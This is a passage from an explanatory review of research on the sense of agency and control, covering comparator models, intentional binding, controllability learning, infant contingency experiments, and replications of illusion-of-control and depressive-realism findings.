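Having control over shocks protected rats only when their brains kept track of what turning the wheel did. To do this, a brain has to distinguish events the animal causes from events that would have happened anyway. Researchers study how people recognise, within a fraction of a second, that their own movement caused a sound or a touch, and how people learn, over many trials, whether their actions make any difference.

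### Comparing predicted and actual sensations

The comparator model is the standard account of how the brain recognises the results of its own movements. It has four steps:

1. Motor areas of the brain send a command to the muscles and a copy of that command to other brain regions.
2. A "forward model", which is a learned simulation of what movements do, uses the copy to predict what the person will feel, see or hear.
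3. The brain compares this prediction with the actual sensation.
4. If the two match closely, the person experiences the event as their own doing. If they differ a lot, it seems to come from outside.

Suppose a person moves a computer mouse 5 cm to the right and has learned that the cursor travels twice as far. The forward model predicts that the cursor will move 10 cm to the right. If it does, the error is zero and the person feels that they moved it. If the cursor goes 10 cm to the left because someone else is using a second mouse, it ends up 20 cm from the predicted place, and the person feels that the movement was not their own.

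The model may also explain why a touch feels less ticklish when people produce it themselves than when it comes from outside. *The Forward Model* attributes this difference to the comparison between expected and actual sensation. In the simplest version, the brain subtracts the expected sensation from the actual one. If a stroke on the arm has a strength of 10 and the brain predicts 8, only 2 remains. The brain doesn't predict a stranger's touch, so that touch keeps its full strength.

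People can feel responsible for an event even when it doesn't match what they expected. A golfer whose shot flies into the trees still knows that she hit the ball. A match can also occur without any control. If someone presses a light switch just as a timer turns on the light, the light comes on as they expected, but they did not cause it.

In 2008, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues proposed that the comparison is only one cue among several. They distinguished the feeling of agency, an immediate sense of having acted, from the judgement of agency, a considered belief about who caused an event. Both can draw on motor predictions, what the person sees, and what they intended or believe about the situation. The golfer can therefore feel that something went wrong and still judge that she hit the ball.

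In a common mathematical version of this idea, each cue is weighted in proportion to its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose a person estimates from their motor prediction that their hand moved 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and from a blurred video that it moved 14 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The reliabilities are 1 and ¼, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 10.8 cm. If a sharper video cuts the visual standard deviation to 0.5 cm, the weights swap and the estimate becomes 13.2 cm. These changing weights help to explain why people sometimes rely more on what they see than on their motor predictions. They also make the theory hard to test, because researchers can fit almost any result by adjusting the weights unless they measure each cue's reliability separately.

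### Do actions and their effects seem closer in time?

People can report whether they caused something, but their answers may reflect what they think ought to be true. Researchers therefore looked for an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) found a possible measure in how people perceive time.

Nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds (ms) later. In separate blocks of trials, they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. They placed the key press 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier than when each event occurred alone. The two events therefore seemed 61 ms closer together.

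The researchers then used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make participants' hands twitch, again with a tone 250 ms later. They placed the twitch 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the events seemed 58 ms further apart. A pulse over another area, which made a click but no movement, shifted each judgement by less than 10 ms. Haggard and colleagues named the shortening of the perceived interval after voluntary actions "intentional binding".

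In a second experiment with 12 people, binding depended on the delay and on whether people could predict it. When the delay was always 250 ms, the tone seemed to come 97 ms early. With fixed delays of 450 and 650 ms, it seemed only 35 and 11 ms early. When the three delays came in random order, the tone seemed 32 ms early at the shortest delay and slightly late at the other two.

Many researchers have since used binding to measure the sense of agency. However, a key press differs from a forced twitch in more than intention. The person also expects the key press and can easily see it as the cause of the tone, while the twitch is a surprise. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that inferences about causes explain even the reversed effect, since the brain would separate events that do not seem to belong together.

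Buehner and Humphreys (2009), in *Causal Binding of Actions to Their Effects*, compared events that people had caused with events they had not, keeping the delay and predictability the same. People responded as if less time had passed before the events they had caused, an effect called binding. Prediction alone therefore cannot explain binding. Intention alone does not seem to be enough either, because a voluntary action produces no binding if it does not cause the later event.

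Buehner later found binding even when a machine pressed the button. Hoerl et al. (2020) discuss the idea that such effects come from a belief that one event caused the other. They compare binding to the results of experiments in which people report two events in the wrong order after being led to believe that the later one was the cause.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to separate intention from what people see and feel. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recording of their own virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. A tone followed each time, and they estimated the delay before it. The delay seemed equally short whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and longer when the button moved by itself. Yet participants reported more agency when they pressed it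 themselves, so the shortening of the perceived delay, called intentional binding, did not track how much agency they felt.

*Intentional binding without intentional action* (NeuroBanter, 2019), by one of the researchers, explains the result as causal binding, in which two sensations seem closer together in space and time if the brain infers that they have a common cause.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result in three experiments with 26 people each. The table shows the average delay that participants estimated, in milliseconds. The actual delay averaged 467 ms.

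| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a virtual hand press it | Saw the button move alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each delay in its own block | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Delays in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Random order, with recordings of the person's own hand | 378 | 410 | 411 |

In all three experiments, the delay seemed shortest when people pressed the button themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann suggest that less precise hand tracking may have affected the original study. Their results don't justify their conclusion that binding depends on intention and not on causality. A button press came before the tone in every condition, so a belief in a causal link could have shortened all the estimates. People who pressed the button also felt their arm move, while those who watched did not, so the difference may not come from intention.

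Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, describe an experiment that handled this problem better. Participants either pressed a key to light a virtual bulb or had the experimenter push their finger down onto it. The delay before the light seemed shorter after either kind of press than after an external event, and the evidence favoured no difference between the two. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) even reports more shortening for passive movements than for voluntary ones at delays of 400 and 600 ms. This shortening, known as binding, may reflect intention in some settings, but it also depends on causal beliefs and bodily sensations, so it is a poor measure of how much control a person feels.

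### Learning whether actions make a difference

Even a perfect measure of agency for single events would not show whether a situation is controllable. To learn that, the person pressing the light switch has to compare what happens when they press it with what happens when they don't.

In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022) propose that people work out what they control by comparing two models of the world. A "spectator" model predicts the next state from the current state alone, while an "actor" model also uses the person's action. A driver needs an actor model because their hand movements help predict where the car will go. A spectator model is enough for a passenger, who can predict the car's path from the driver's hand movements but not from their own.

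Both models learn from errors. After the person takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, the estimated probability of that result rises:

Spectator: new p(s′|s) = old p(s′|s) + α × [1 − old p(s′|s)]

Actor: new p(s′|s, a) = old p(s′|s, a) + α × [1 − old p(s′|s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the probabilities of results that did not occur shrink by a factor of 1 − α. The evidence for control, Ω, then moves towards the difference between the two predictions:

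new Ω = old Ω + α_Ω × [p(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s) − old Ω]

Suppose a person sees a square on a screen. A yellow button always changes it to a circle, and a blue button always changes it to a triangle. If the person presses each button half the time, the spectator model learns to give each result a probability of 0.5, while the actor model learns to give the correct result a probability of 1. Once both models have learned this, the difference between these probabilities is 0.5 on every trial. If Ω then starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches 0.05 after one trial and about 0.33 after ten. If the square instead turned into a circle whichever button the person pressed, the person would have no control over the result. Both models would learn to give the circle a probability of 1, so Ω would stay at 0 even though the actor model would predict the result as well as before.

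Ω approximates a quantity known as transfer entropy:

TE = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S, A)

H(S′|S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next state when only the current state is known, and H(S′|S, A) is the uncertainty when the action is also known. In the example, knowing the action reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. This equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two buttons' results.

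Both measures fall when a person favours one action. If they press yellow 90% of the time, the spectator model learns that a circle nearly always follows, so the average difference between the models falls to 0.18 and the transfer entropy to 0.47 bits. If they press only yellow, both fall to 0, although the buttons have not changed. People therefore have to vary their actions to find out whether they have control, and someone who has stopped trying may never discover that they do.

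Ligneul and colleagues tested the theory with a task that had three shapes and three colours of button. After six or seven moves, participants predicted which shape would follow each of two actions in the same state. If they gave different answers, they presumably thought their actions mattered. The task switched without warning between hidden rules that made the shapes controllable and hidden rules that made them uncontrollable. Reaching a particular shape earned no reward, so a preference for certain outcomes could not distort the results.

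The model with both a spectator and an actor fitted people's predictions better than the actor model alone. Around rule changes, it was correct 72.1% of the time about whether people treated the situation as controllable, compared with 66.5% for the actor model. It also did better than a model that estimated control from the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This suggests that people don't calculate quite this divergence when they judge how much control they have, although it is a good description of how much control a situation offers.

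In brain scans of 32 people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, fell as the actor model's advantage over the other model grew. If the striatum responded to evidence of control as it does to a reward, its activity should have risen. The signal looks more like surprise at the result of one's own action, which may be a different process from the striatum's response to a cue that signals an upcoming choice. The medial prefrontal cortex is also the region that had to stay active for control to protect male rats.

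Ligneul and colleagues then gave 54 other people mild electric shocks before the task. Half could learn which keys prevented the shocks, while their yoked partners received the same shocks whatever they pressed. In the task, which involved no shocks, the partners needed more evidence before they treated a rule as controllable. They also gave the same prediction for both actions more often, although this difference was only just reliable. The two groups did not differ reliably in speed or accuracy, so the partners had not simply lost interest. The more anxious partners relied more on the spectator model.

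The researchers conclude that uncontrollable stress lowers people's estimates of control. However, the experiment had no group without shocks, so the people who could control the shocks may instead have raised their estimates. Maier and Seligman's revised theory, in which animals learn that they have control, would predict this.

### Failing on purpose to find out who has control

People can learn this faster by choosing informative actions. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* describes a learner who already knows all the possible rules and can pick a diagnostic action from the start, instead of slowly comparing averages. This takes more working memory, because the learner has to keep all the rules in mind.

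It is harder to find a diagnostic action when another person's efforts affect the same result. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* (2021), only one of two players controlled the outcome at any time, and participants had to infer which one from both players' choices. Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, studied shared control. Participants played simple games, such as judging when a hidden rolling ball would pass a target, alongside another player they could not see. They received a single score:

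score = own performance × control + other's performance × (1 − control)

Participants can work out how much control they have by failing on purpose. This reduces their own performance to 0, so the score comes only from the other player's contribution. The drop from their normal score, divided by their usual performance, equals their share of the control. Suppose a participant usually performs at 80, the other player performs at 50, and the participant has 25% of the control. A normal round scores 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5, and a deliberate failure scores 0.75 × 50 = 37.5. The difference is 20, and 20 / 80 = 0.25.

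Participants failed on purpose, mostly when it was useful. When they did not know how much control they had, they failed deliberately in 29% of rounds in the scanner and 25% online. When they played alone and could learn little from failing, the rates were 4% and 2%. Their ratings of their own performance, the other player's performance and their control became more accurate after deliberate failures. They also adjusted their estimates of control roughly in line with the formula, inferring more control when failing made a large difference to the score.

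These percentages overstate how common the strategy is. The researchers left 30 online participants out of most analyses because they never failed on purpose or said they had not, and excluded three people from the scanned group because they failed on purpose too rarely. Failing also did not reduce participants' bonuses, which depended on accurate ratings rather than high scores. In ordinary teamwork, people would have to give up some success to learn how much they contribute.

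Activity in the supramarginal gyrus, in the lower parietal lobe, tracked both the deliberate failures and people's estimates of control. Patients with damage there can confuse their own hand movements with someone else's. Spiering and colleagues suggest that this region helps divide credit between people, while the prefrontal regions involved in the shape task help work out whether one's actions affect the outcome at all. But the social setting may not explain the difference in brain regions, because the two tasks also differed in their outcomes and in how people explored, and participants knew that a computer generated the other player's results.

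### Do people repeat actions just because they have effects?

In the shape task and the shared games, people had to know what they controlled to answer accurately, so their efforts to find out do not show that they wanted control. In 2015, the psychologists Noam Karsh and Baruch Eitam looked for more direct evidence by letting people choose freely between keys that differed in how often a press produced a brief visual effect. People earned nothing for producing the effect, but they tended to press the more effective keys more often and more quickly.

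Earlier experiments by Eitam and colleagues found that people respond faster when each key press immediately produces a trivial effect. This speedup depended on people being able to clearly link the effect to their action, and it was smaller when the effect was delayed. This suggests that an effect encourages an action when the brain registers the effect as self-caused, which would connect the comparator model to motivation. Infants' responses to events they cause suggest that the same may be true much earlier in life.

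There are other explanations. A flash may confirm that the computer has registered a key press, so the person can move on sooner. It may also be more interesting than a blank screen, in which case people would press the more effective key to see the flash, not to cause it. A yoked comparison could test this second explanation. One key would produce flashes, and the other would do nothing while the same number of flashes appeared anyway.

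If two keys produced the same flash equally often, both could be highly effective, but choosing between them would give the person no control. A preference for effective keys is therefore more direct evidence for White's idea of effectance than for a need for control. If effectance is the reason, the preference should fade as the flash loses its novelty. People also give up almost nothing by pressing one key more often than another, so this preference may be much weaker than the one that leads them to give up money to make their own decisions.

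## Do infants enjoy making things happen?

Adults press a key more often when it makes a light flash, but they have had decades to learn that producing effects is useful. Psychologists have therefore looked for an early form of the motive in infants, who have had only weeks or months to learn this. Infants cannot report what they feel, so researchers infer it from how the infants kick, look, smile and cry.

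### Kicking to move a mobile

The best-known experiment on this subject began when the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier was trying to calm her crying six-week-old son while she studied for her exams, according to *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021). She tied his foot to the mobile above him with a silk belt, and he began to kick more.

In 1969, Rovee and Rovee published a controlled test with infants aged two and three months. A ribbon connected one ankle to a mobile, and stronger kicks moved the mobile more. *Choice responding in infants and preschoolers* (Cushing, 1987) reports that the infants doubled their rate of kicking within three minutes, and that most had tripled it within six. When kicking no longer moved the mobile, they returned to their original rate. Other infants, who saw the mobile move independently of their kicks, did not kick more.

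That comparison suggests that a moving mobile does not simply excite infants into kicking. In a 1978 experiment, when researchers rewarded kicks of the less active leg instead, all 13 infants switched to it, and four of five switched again when the rule changed back. This supports the same conclusion, because general excitement should affect both legs. But *Infants in Control* (Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study in which the increase in kicking was not specific to the connected leg. The method also seems to work less reliably in laboratories than in infants' homes, according to *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021).

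Even if infants learn exactly which leg moves the mobile, they may kick only because they want to see it move.

### How could an infant tell that it has control?

The psychologist John S. Watson proposed that infants use both the probability of the effect given the action and the probability of the action given the effect.

Suppose an infant watches a mobile for 120 seconds, and each second either contains a kick or does not. The table shows three cases.

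| Case | Seconds with a kick | Mobile moves in those seconds | Mobile moves in other seconds | Effect given action | Action given effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicks move the mobile | 30 | 24 | 0 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 24/24 = 1.00 |
| Mobile moves by itself | 30 | 24 | 72 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 24/96 = 0.25 |
| Mobile moves by itself, infant kicks almost constantly | 110 | 88 | 8 | 88/110 = 0.80 | 88/96 = 0.92 |

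The first probability is 0.80 in every case, so an infant that only noticed how often its kicks worked would think it always had control. The second probability separates the first two cases. In the second case, where the mobile moves by itself, only a quarter of its movements coincide with a kick, as expected by chance, because the infant kicks in a quarter of the seconds. The infant in the third case also has no control, but its second probability is nearly as high as in the first case. To find out that the mobile moves without its kicks, this infant has to stop kicking for a while.

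Watson tested infants with a pillow under their legs that turned the mobile. Sen and Gredebäck report that how quickly the infants learned depended both on how likely the mobile was to move after a kick and on how likely it was to move without one. Infants therefore seem to use both kinds of evidence, but they may not calculate Watson's two probabilities, because they would use the same evidence if they compared what happens with and without a kick.

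Looking time is a poor measure of how much infants like control. *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency* (Bahrick and Watson, 1985) found that five-month-olds looked longer at a display they did not control than at one they did. Infants may recognize themselves when a display perfectly matches their own movements, and by this age they may find other things more interesting.

### Smiling at a mobile

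In 1972, Watson and Ramey reported on two-month-olds who had a mobile at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Mothers of infants who controlled their mobile described a lot of smiling, cooing and laughing. Two said their baby's first broad smiles were at the mobile, and that smiles at the parents came a few days later. These descriptions come from interviews, and the researchers did not count smiles, so the study does not show how much more infants smiled when they had control.

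*Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy* (Watson, Hayes and Vietze) describes a similar change in an eight-month-old girl whose development was like that of a six-week-old. As she learned to turn a mobile by kicking, she started smiling at both the mobile and her mother. Because this is a single case, we can't rule out that she would have started smiling anyway.

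Later researchers recorded infants' expressions during the experiment. In a 1979 study that Cushing reviews, ten infants saw two mobiles in turn, one that moved when they kicked and one that stayed still. Five of them smiled or cooed at the first mobile, and none did at the second. Because only the first mobile moved, the infants may have enjoyed watching it move rather than making it move.

In *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*, Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990) used a better comparison. They tested 80 infants, 20 each at two, four, six and eight months. For 48 of them, pulling an arm produced sounds and pictures. The other 32 were yoked controls. Infants whose pulls produced the sounds and pictures showed more interest and joy while they learned than the yoked controls did.

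This is some of the best evidence that infants enjoy control, because the yoked infants also received the stimulus. But the difference in joy may partly reflect better timing. An infant who pulls its arm is awake and active when the pictures appear, while a yoked infant may be drowsy or looking away. Infants with control can also predict when the pictures will come.

### Anger when control ends

When the sounds and pictures stopped, the infants who had controlled them showed more anger than the yoked infants. In a companion report, *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy*, Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis (1990) found that infants of all four ages also pulled their arms more often than they had during learning. Infants who pulled more tended to show anger at the same time. Temperament was not related to how they reacted.

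The yoked infants lost the pictures too, so that loss does not fully explain the anger. But only the infants with control had learned that pulling brought a reward. Animals often respond more vigorously for a time when a reward they have learned to expect doesn't arrive, and they can feel this frustration without valuing control itself.

To separate the effects of control and reward, researchers have to take away the control and leave the reward. DeCasper and Carstens did this in 1981 with newborns, who could turn on a recording of singing by changing how they sucked. Cushing reports that newborns fussed and cried when the singing continued but no longer depended on their sucking. Newborns who heard singing they couldn't control from the start did not find it unpleasant. Together with the findings on four-month-olds that Leotti and colleagues cite, this suggests that infants dislike losing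 control even when they keep the reward. But they also lose the ability to predict the reward, and either loss could upset them.

The facial expressions are also hard to interpret. Sullivan, who worked on both 1990 reports, now accepts that researchers have largely discredited the idea that each emotion has its own expression. In *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026) treat a smile as a sign that an infant's arousal has changed, not necessarily that the infant is happy. They treat anger as a push to regain something, which fits the increase in arm pulling better than general distress does.

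### Control over a frightening toy

If infants like control only because it brings pleasant things, control over something unpleasant should have little appeal. Megan Gunnar gave infants control over a toy that could frighten them. She also tested whether a warning signal before the toy started would have the same effect as control.

*Control, warning signals, and distress in infancy* (1980) reports two experiments, the first with 66 infants aged 12 months. Infants who could start a toy themselves approached it more, and boys who could do so also showed less fear. A warning signal did not make infants approach the toy, and it made girls more afraid. Prediction alone therefore cannot explain the benefit of control at this age, though many of the animal experiments leave that explanation open.

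The second experiment tested 120 infants aged six, nine or 12 months. Control reduced fussing and crying only at 12 months, although it made six-month-olds more willing to touch the toy or stay near it. Gunnar attributed the change with age to cognitive development. Younger infants may enjoy starting a toy without understanding that they can also leave it off.

### Measuring legs and eyes

Recent experiments record infants' movements far more precisely. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, used infrared cameras to track the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months, 100 times a second. The experiment had four phases:

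1. The mobile stayed still for two minutes.
2. The experimenter moved it for two minutes, taking care not to match the infant's movements.
3. For up to six minutes, the infant moved it with one foot.
4. The researchers untied the foot, and the mobile stayed still for two minutes.

Infants moved their feet 34% less when the experimenter moved the mobile than when it was still. They often froze to watch it move. This is good evidence that infants don't kick more simply because a moving mobile excites them.

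When the infants gained control, they still froze at first whenever the mobile moved. They then alternated between bursts of movement and pauses, typically of two or three seconds each. The pauses gave them the information that the constantly kicking infant in the table lacks. The connected foot moved an average of 6.4 metres in the first minute of control and 10.1 metres in each infant's most active minute. The foot kept moving at 10.3 metres a minute after the researchers untied it.

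Some infants increased their kicking suddenly and others slowly. Sloan and colleagues interpret a sudden increase as the moment an infant realises it is in control, and the movement after untying as an attempt to regain control. But an infant can start kicking faster without realising anything, and Bednarski and colleagues suggest that kicking after the mobile stops may express frustration. Picking each infant's most active minute also exaggerates the increase. Since every infant went through the phases in the same order, some of the later movement may have been restlessness.

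Bednarski and colleagues looked for more deliberate control in 45 infants aged six to ten months. They used eye movements, which infants master earlier than reaching. Infants saw a picture for five seconds, with objects in two opposite corners. A plain colour then covered the picture, and a small square of the cover disappeared wherever they looked. After up to 30 seconds, their gaze stopped having any effect. The objects were in different corners on different trials, so infants had to change where they looked to uncover them.

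The researchers subtracted the time infants looked at the empty corners from the time they looked at the corners with objects, and divided the result by their total looking time. A score of 0 means no preference. Infants scored 0.28 while they could see the whole picture and 0.19 while they uncovered it. They still scored 0.19 after their gaze stopped uncovering the picture, and excluding looks at visible parts of the objects hardly changed that score.

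The score rose from 0.15 in the first half of the uncovering phase to 0.22 in the second. Bednarski and colleagues argue that infants were learning to use their control. But more of each object was visible by then and could have attracted their gaze, and the researchers excluded visible parts only from the last phase. Infants may also look where they remember seeing an object, whether or not looking uncovers it. A yoked group would test both explanations. The experiment tested whether infants could control their gaze to see something interesting, not whether they enjoyed doing so or had anything like an adult's sense of agency.

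### Do young children choose control?

Cushing tested preference directly with 21 children aged 12 to 51 months. They could touch either of two panels to see 15 seconds of cartoon slides. On one panel, each further press brought up the next slide. On the other, the slides changed by themselves, at the same times as when the child had last controlled them. This matched the slides and their pace, so only control differed.

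In each block of five choices, the children picked the panel they controlled 2.5 times on average and the other 2.4 times. They paid about equal attention to both. Some had clearly noticed the difference. One of the older children called one panel "the good one" and complained that the other did not work, but kept choosing both. Others pressed the panel they did not control rapidly, as if trying to make it respond. The children may have found a panel that seemed broken an interesting problem, which would hide a preference for control. With 21 children, the experiment could also have missed a weak preference.

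Older children did prefer control in a 1970 experiment by Singh. Children aged about six could get marbles by pressing a lever ten times, or sit in another chair and receive them free at the same rate. They got more of their marbles by pressing. As with animals that work for food when they could have it free, the children may have pressed because they wanted something to do.

### Is the motive innate?

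The newborns who fussed when they lost control are the strongest evidence for an innate motive, because they'd had almost no time to learn that control is useful. Infants in the mobile experiments are usually at least two months old, so they could already have learned this.

But much of this early behavior could come from more general tendencies. An infant who likes moving objects, repeats whatever makes them move and gets frustrated when they stop would kick, smile and get angry as the infants in these experiments did. These tendencies may well be innate, but they are not a desire for control. They don't as easily explain why infants with control showed more joy than their yoked partners, or why newborns were distressed while the singing continued.

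Age is weak evidence for whether infants inherit or learn a preference for control. Control did not reduce distress at a frightening toy until 12 months, but an inherited response can also take a year to develop, as walking does. Experience clearly affects how infants use control. In *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* (Williams and Corbetta, 2016), infants under three months old practiced with a toy for two weeks. Those whose toy moved and made sounds only when they touched it became better at reaching, while those whose toy moved constantly did not. In a 1977 experiment by Finkelstein and Ramey, infants who had learned to produce pictures and music by pulling an arm later did better on a different task. Infants who had received the same kind of stimulation without control did not improve. Early success at controlling something may therefore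 teach infants to look for control elsewhere.

If infants have an innate motive, it may be closer to White's effectance, which fades with familiarity, than to a lasting need for control. Infants in the same study pulled less by the fourth day of arm-pulling sessions, apparently because the pictures and music no longer interested them. But in a second experiment, six-month-olds kept moving a lever at a high rate from day to day, so interest in producing an effect does not always fade so quickly.

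## What do people do when they have no real control?

Newborns fussed when their sucking no longer controlled the singing they heard, and many rats became passive after shocks they could not stop. Adults can also respond to a lack of control by changing what they believe. Psychologists have proposed that people persuade themselves they can affect chance events, or come to believe more strongly in a God, a government or a hidden pattern that keeps the world in order. If either proposal is right, people want control, or something close to it, so much that they imagine having it. Both proposals are based on famous experiments whose results have held up poorly in larger ones.

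### Do people think their own lottery ticket is more likely to win?

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of success higher than the real odds justify. She proposed that people treat a game of chance like a game of skill when it has features normally associated with skill, namely competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

Her best-known experiment tested the effect of choice. According to *Deployment of Personal Luck*, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at their workplaces, letting some pick their own ticket and giving one to the others. Before the draw, the experimenter asked how much they would sell their ticket for. People who had picked their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of the six studies, in which people received their ticket either in parts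 over several days or all at once. When offered a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of those who had received theirs in parts kept it, compared with 32% of those who had received it all at once.

People may ask a high price for a ticket they chose without thinking it is more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that Langer's tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may simply have liked their ticket more. They may also have expected to regret giving up a ticket they had chosen if it won. Bar-Hillel and Neter found evidence that regret matters. They gave students a lottery ticket, then offered them a small payment to swap it for another. Fewer than half agreed, but over 90% agreed to the same offer when they had a pen instead of a ticket. The researchers ruled out the explanation that students overestimated their own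 ticket's chance of winning.

The original result has also been hard to repeat. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried four times without success. Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, expecting at the start to find a robust effect. In the first nine, people either chose or received lottery numbers, roulette colours or identical-looking chocolates. Those who chose did not bet more money, expect a better chocolate or feel more likely to win.

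These measures did change when choosing improved the chance of winning. In one lottery, each of six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, and people bet an average of $0.18 whether or not they had chosen their number. In another version, the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so people who chose could pick a better number. They bet $0.25, while people who received a random number bet $0.20.

Choosing did seem to have an effect when people estimated the exact chance that their box held a prize. With three boxes, people who had chosen gave theirs a 35.6% chance on average, and people who had not gave theirs 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that some people had a favourite box from the start. Suppose a quarter of people think the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If the believers can choose, they take the middle box, and the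 average estimate for a chosen box is:

¼ × 50% + ¾ × 33.3% = 37.5%

If a computer assigns the boxes at random, the average is 33.3%. The gap of about four points appears even though choosing a box has not changed anyone's beliefs.

To test this, the researchers asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. About a quarter to a third of these people already thought the boxes had unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal. If choosing created an illusion, people should also have rated their favourite box more highly after choosing, but they did not. In the final experiment, the average estimate for the favourite box was 38.0% beforehand, 37.3% after choosing and 40.6% after receiving a random box.

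*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal chances was 20.7% beforehand, 22.0% after choosing and 22.2% after receiving a random box. People who agreed more with statements such as "the number 13 is unlucky" were more likely to give unequal chances, as were people with more severe gambling problems. A person can hold such superstitions about luck or fate without feeling in control of either.

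These experiments do not fully rule out an illusion of control. They mostly tested single decisions with small prizes, and they measured whether people expected to win rather than whether they felt in control. The students in the experiment by Cramer and colleagues did report some control when they picked between letters whose effects they did not know. Langer's other three features may also matter more than choice.

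But the results agree with Munuera and colleagues' finding that misjudged odds do not explain the preference for free choice. People also do not always want a choice that makes no difference. In one of the chocolate experiments, Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people decide whether to pick a chocolate themselves or receive a random one, and only 31% wanted to pick.

### Are depressed people more realistic about control?

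In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked college students to estimate how much control a button gave them over a green light. Depressed students were better at recognising when they had none, while non-depressed students tended to overestimate their control. This result led to the theory of depressive realism, according to which depressed people see the world more accurately and an illusion of control is a normal part of good mental health.

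Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the task with 246 online workers and 134 students, and measured symptoms of depression with a questionnaire. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes the method. In each of 40 rounds, people chose whether to press the button, then saw either a lit bulb or a black box. The light came on in a quarter of the rounds for one group and three quarters for another, whether or not they pressed. A third group had some control over the light.

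The original pattern did not appear. Among students, symptoms of depression were only weakly related, if at all, to how much control they thought they had. Among online workers, people with more symptoms overestimated their control, although the researchers suspect that anxiety may explain this. The experiment with students had 134 participants, which gave it about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, so it could have missed a weaker one. It also measured symptoms rather than diagnosed depression.

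The link between depression and the illusion of control may depend on the task. *Are depressive symptoms positively or negatively associated with the illusion of control* reports that students with more symptoms showed less illusion of control on the button task, as Alloy and Abramson had found, but more when they tried to influence a random event with their minds. If depression made people realistic, it should have reduced the illusion in both tasks.

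How often people press the button could also matter, as it does for infants who kick almost constantly. If the light comes on in 75% of rounds whatever a person does, and the person doesn't press in only four rounds, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will come on in two or fewer of those four. Pressing will then seem to help. If depressed people are less active, they could therefore judge control more accurately without being more realistic in general.

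### Erring towards the middle

People may overestimate their control in these tasks simply because they have very little. If someone has no control, their estimate can only be correct or too high. If nine people out of ten correctly say they have no control and the tenth says 30%, the average estimate is 3%, which is too high even though almost everyone was right.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, proposed that people make imperfect estimates of control at every level. A simple way to describe this is to suppose that people who are unsure combine what they have seen with a guess near the middle of the scale:

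estimate = w × observed control + (1 − w) × 50%

Here w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence is clearer. With w = 0.8, a person with 15% control estimates 22%, and a person with 85% control estimates 78%. If people instead overestimated their control because they wanted it, the second person should estimate more than 85%.

In another post, *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins describes how the researchers tested this. People clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the clicks worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People with no control or 15% control thought they had more than they did, while people with 85% control thought they had less. People with full control judged it accurately, presumably because their clicks never failed.

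Other researchers have questioned the data in some of Francesca Gino's papers. Many Co-Authors, a project set up afterwards, reports that Gino handled all the data files for this one. Don Moore, a co-author, never had access to the raw data. But Moore has since repeated the second of the three studies and got largely the same results, so the main finding does not depend only on the original data.

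Misleading evidence can also make people overconfident. In a second 1975 paper, Langer and Roth reported that people who won often early in a game of pure chance thought they were better at predicting its results. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022). FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, a record of attempts to replicate the paper, lists theirs as a success with a smaller effect than expected, and a second as mixed.

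This illusion is one of the better supported, but it does not require a desire for control. Luck alone leads someone to call eight of the first ten coin tosses correctly only about 5% of the time. A person who does so has some reason to wonder whether they can predict the coin, although what they know about coins should outweigh this evidence.

### Do people turn to God or see patterns when they lose control?

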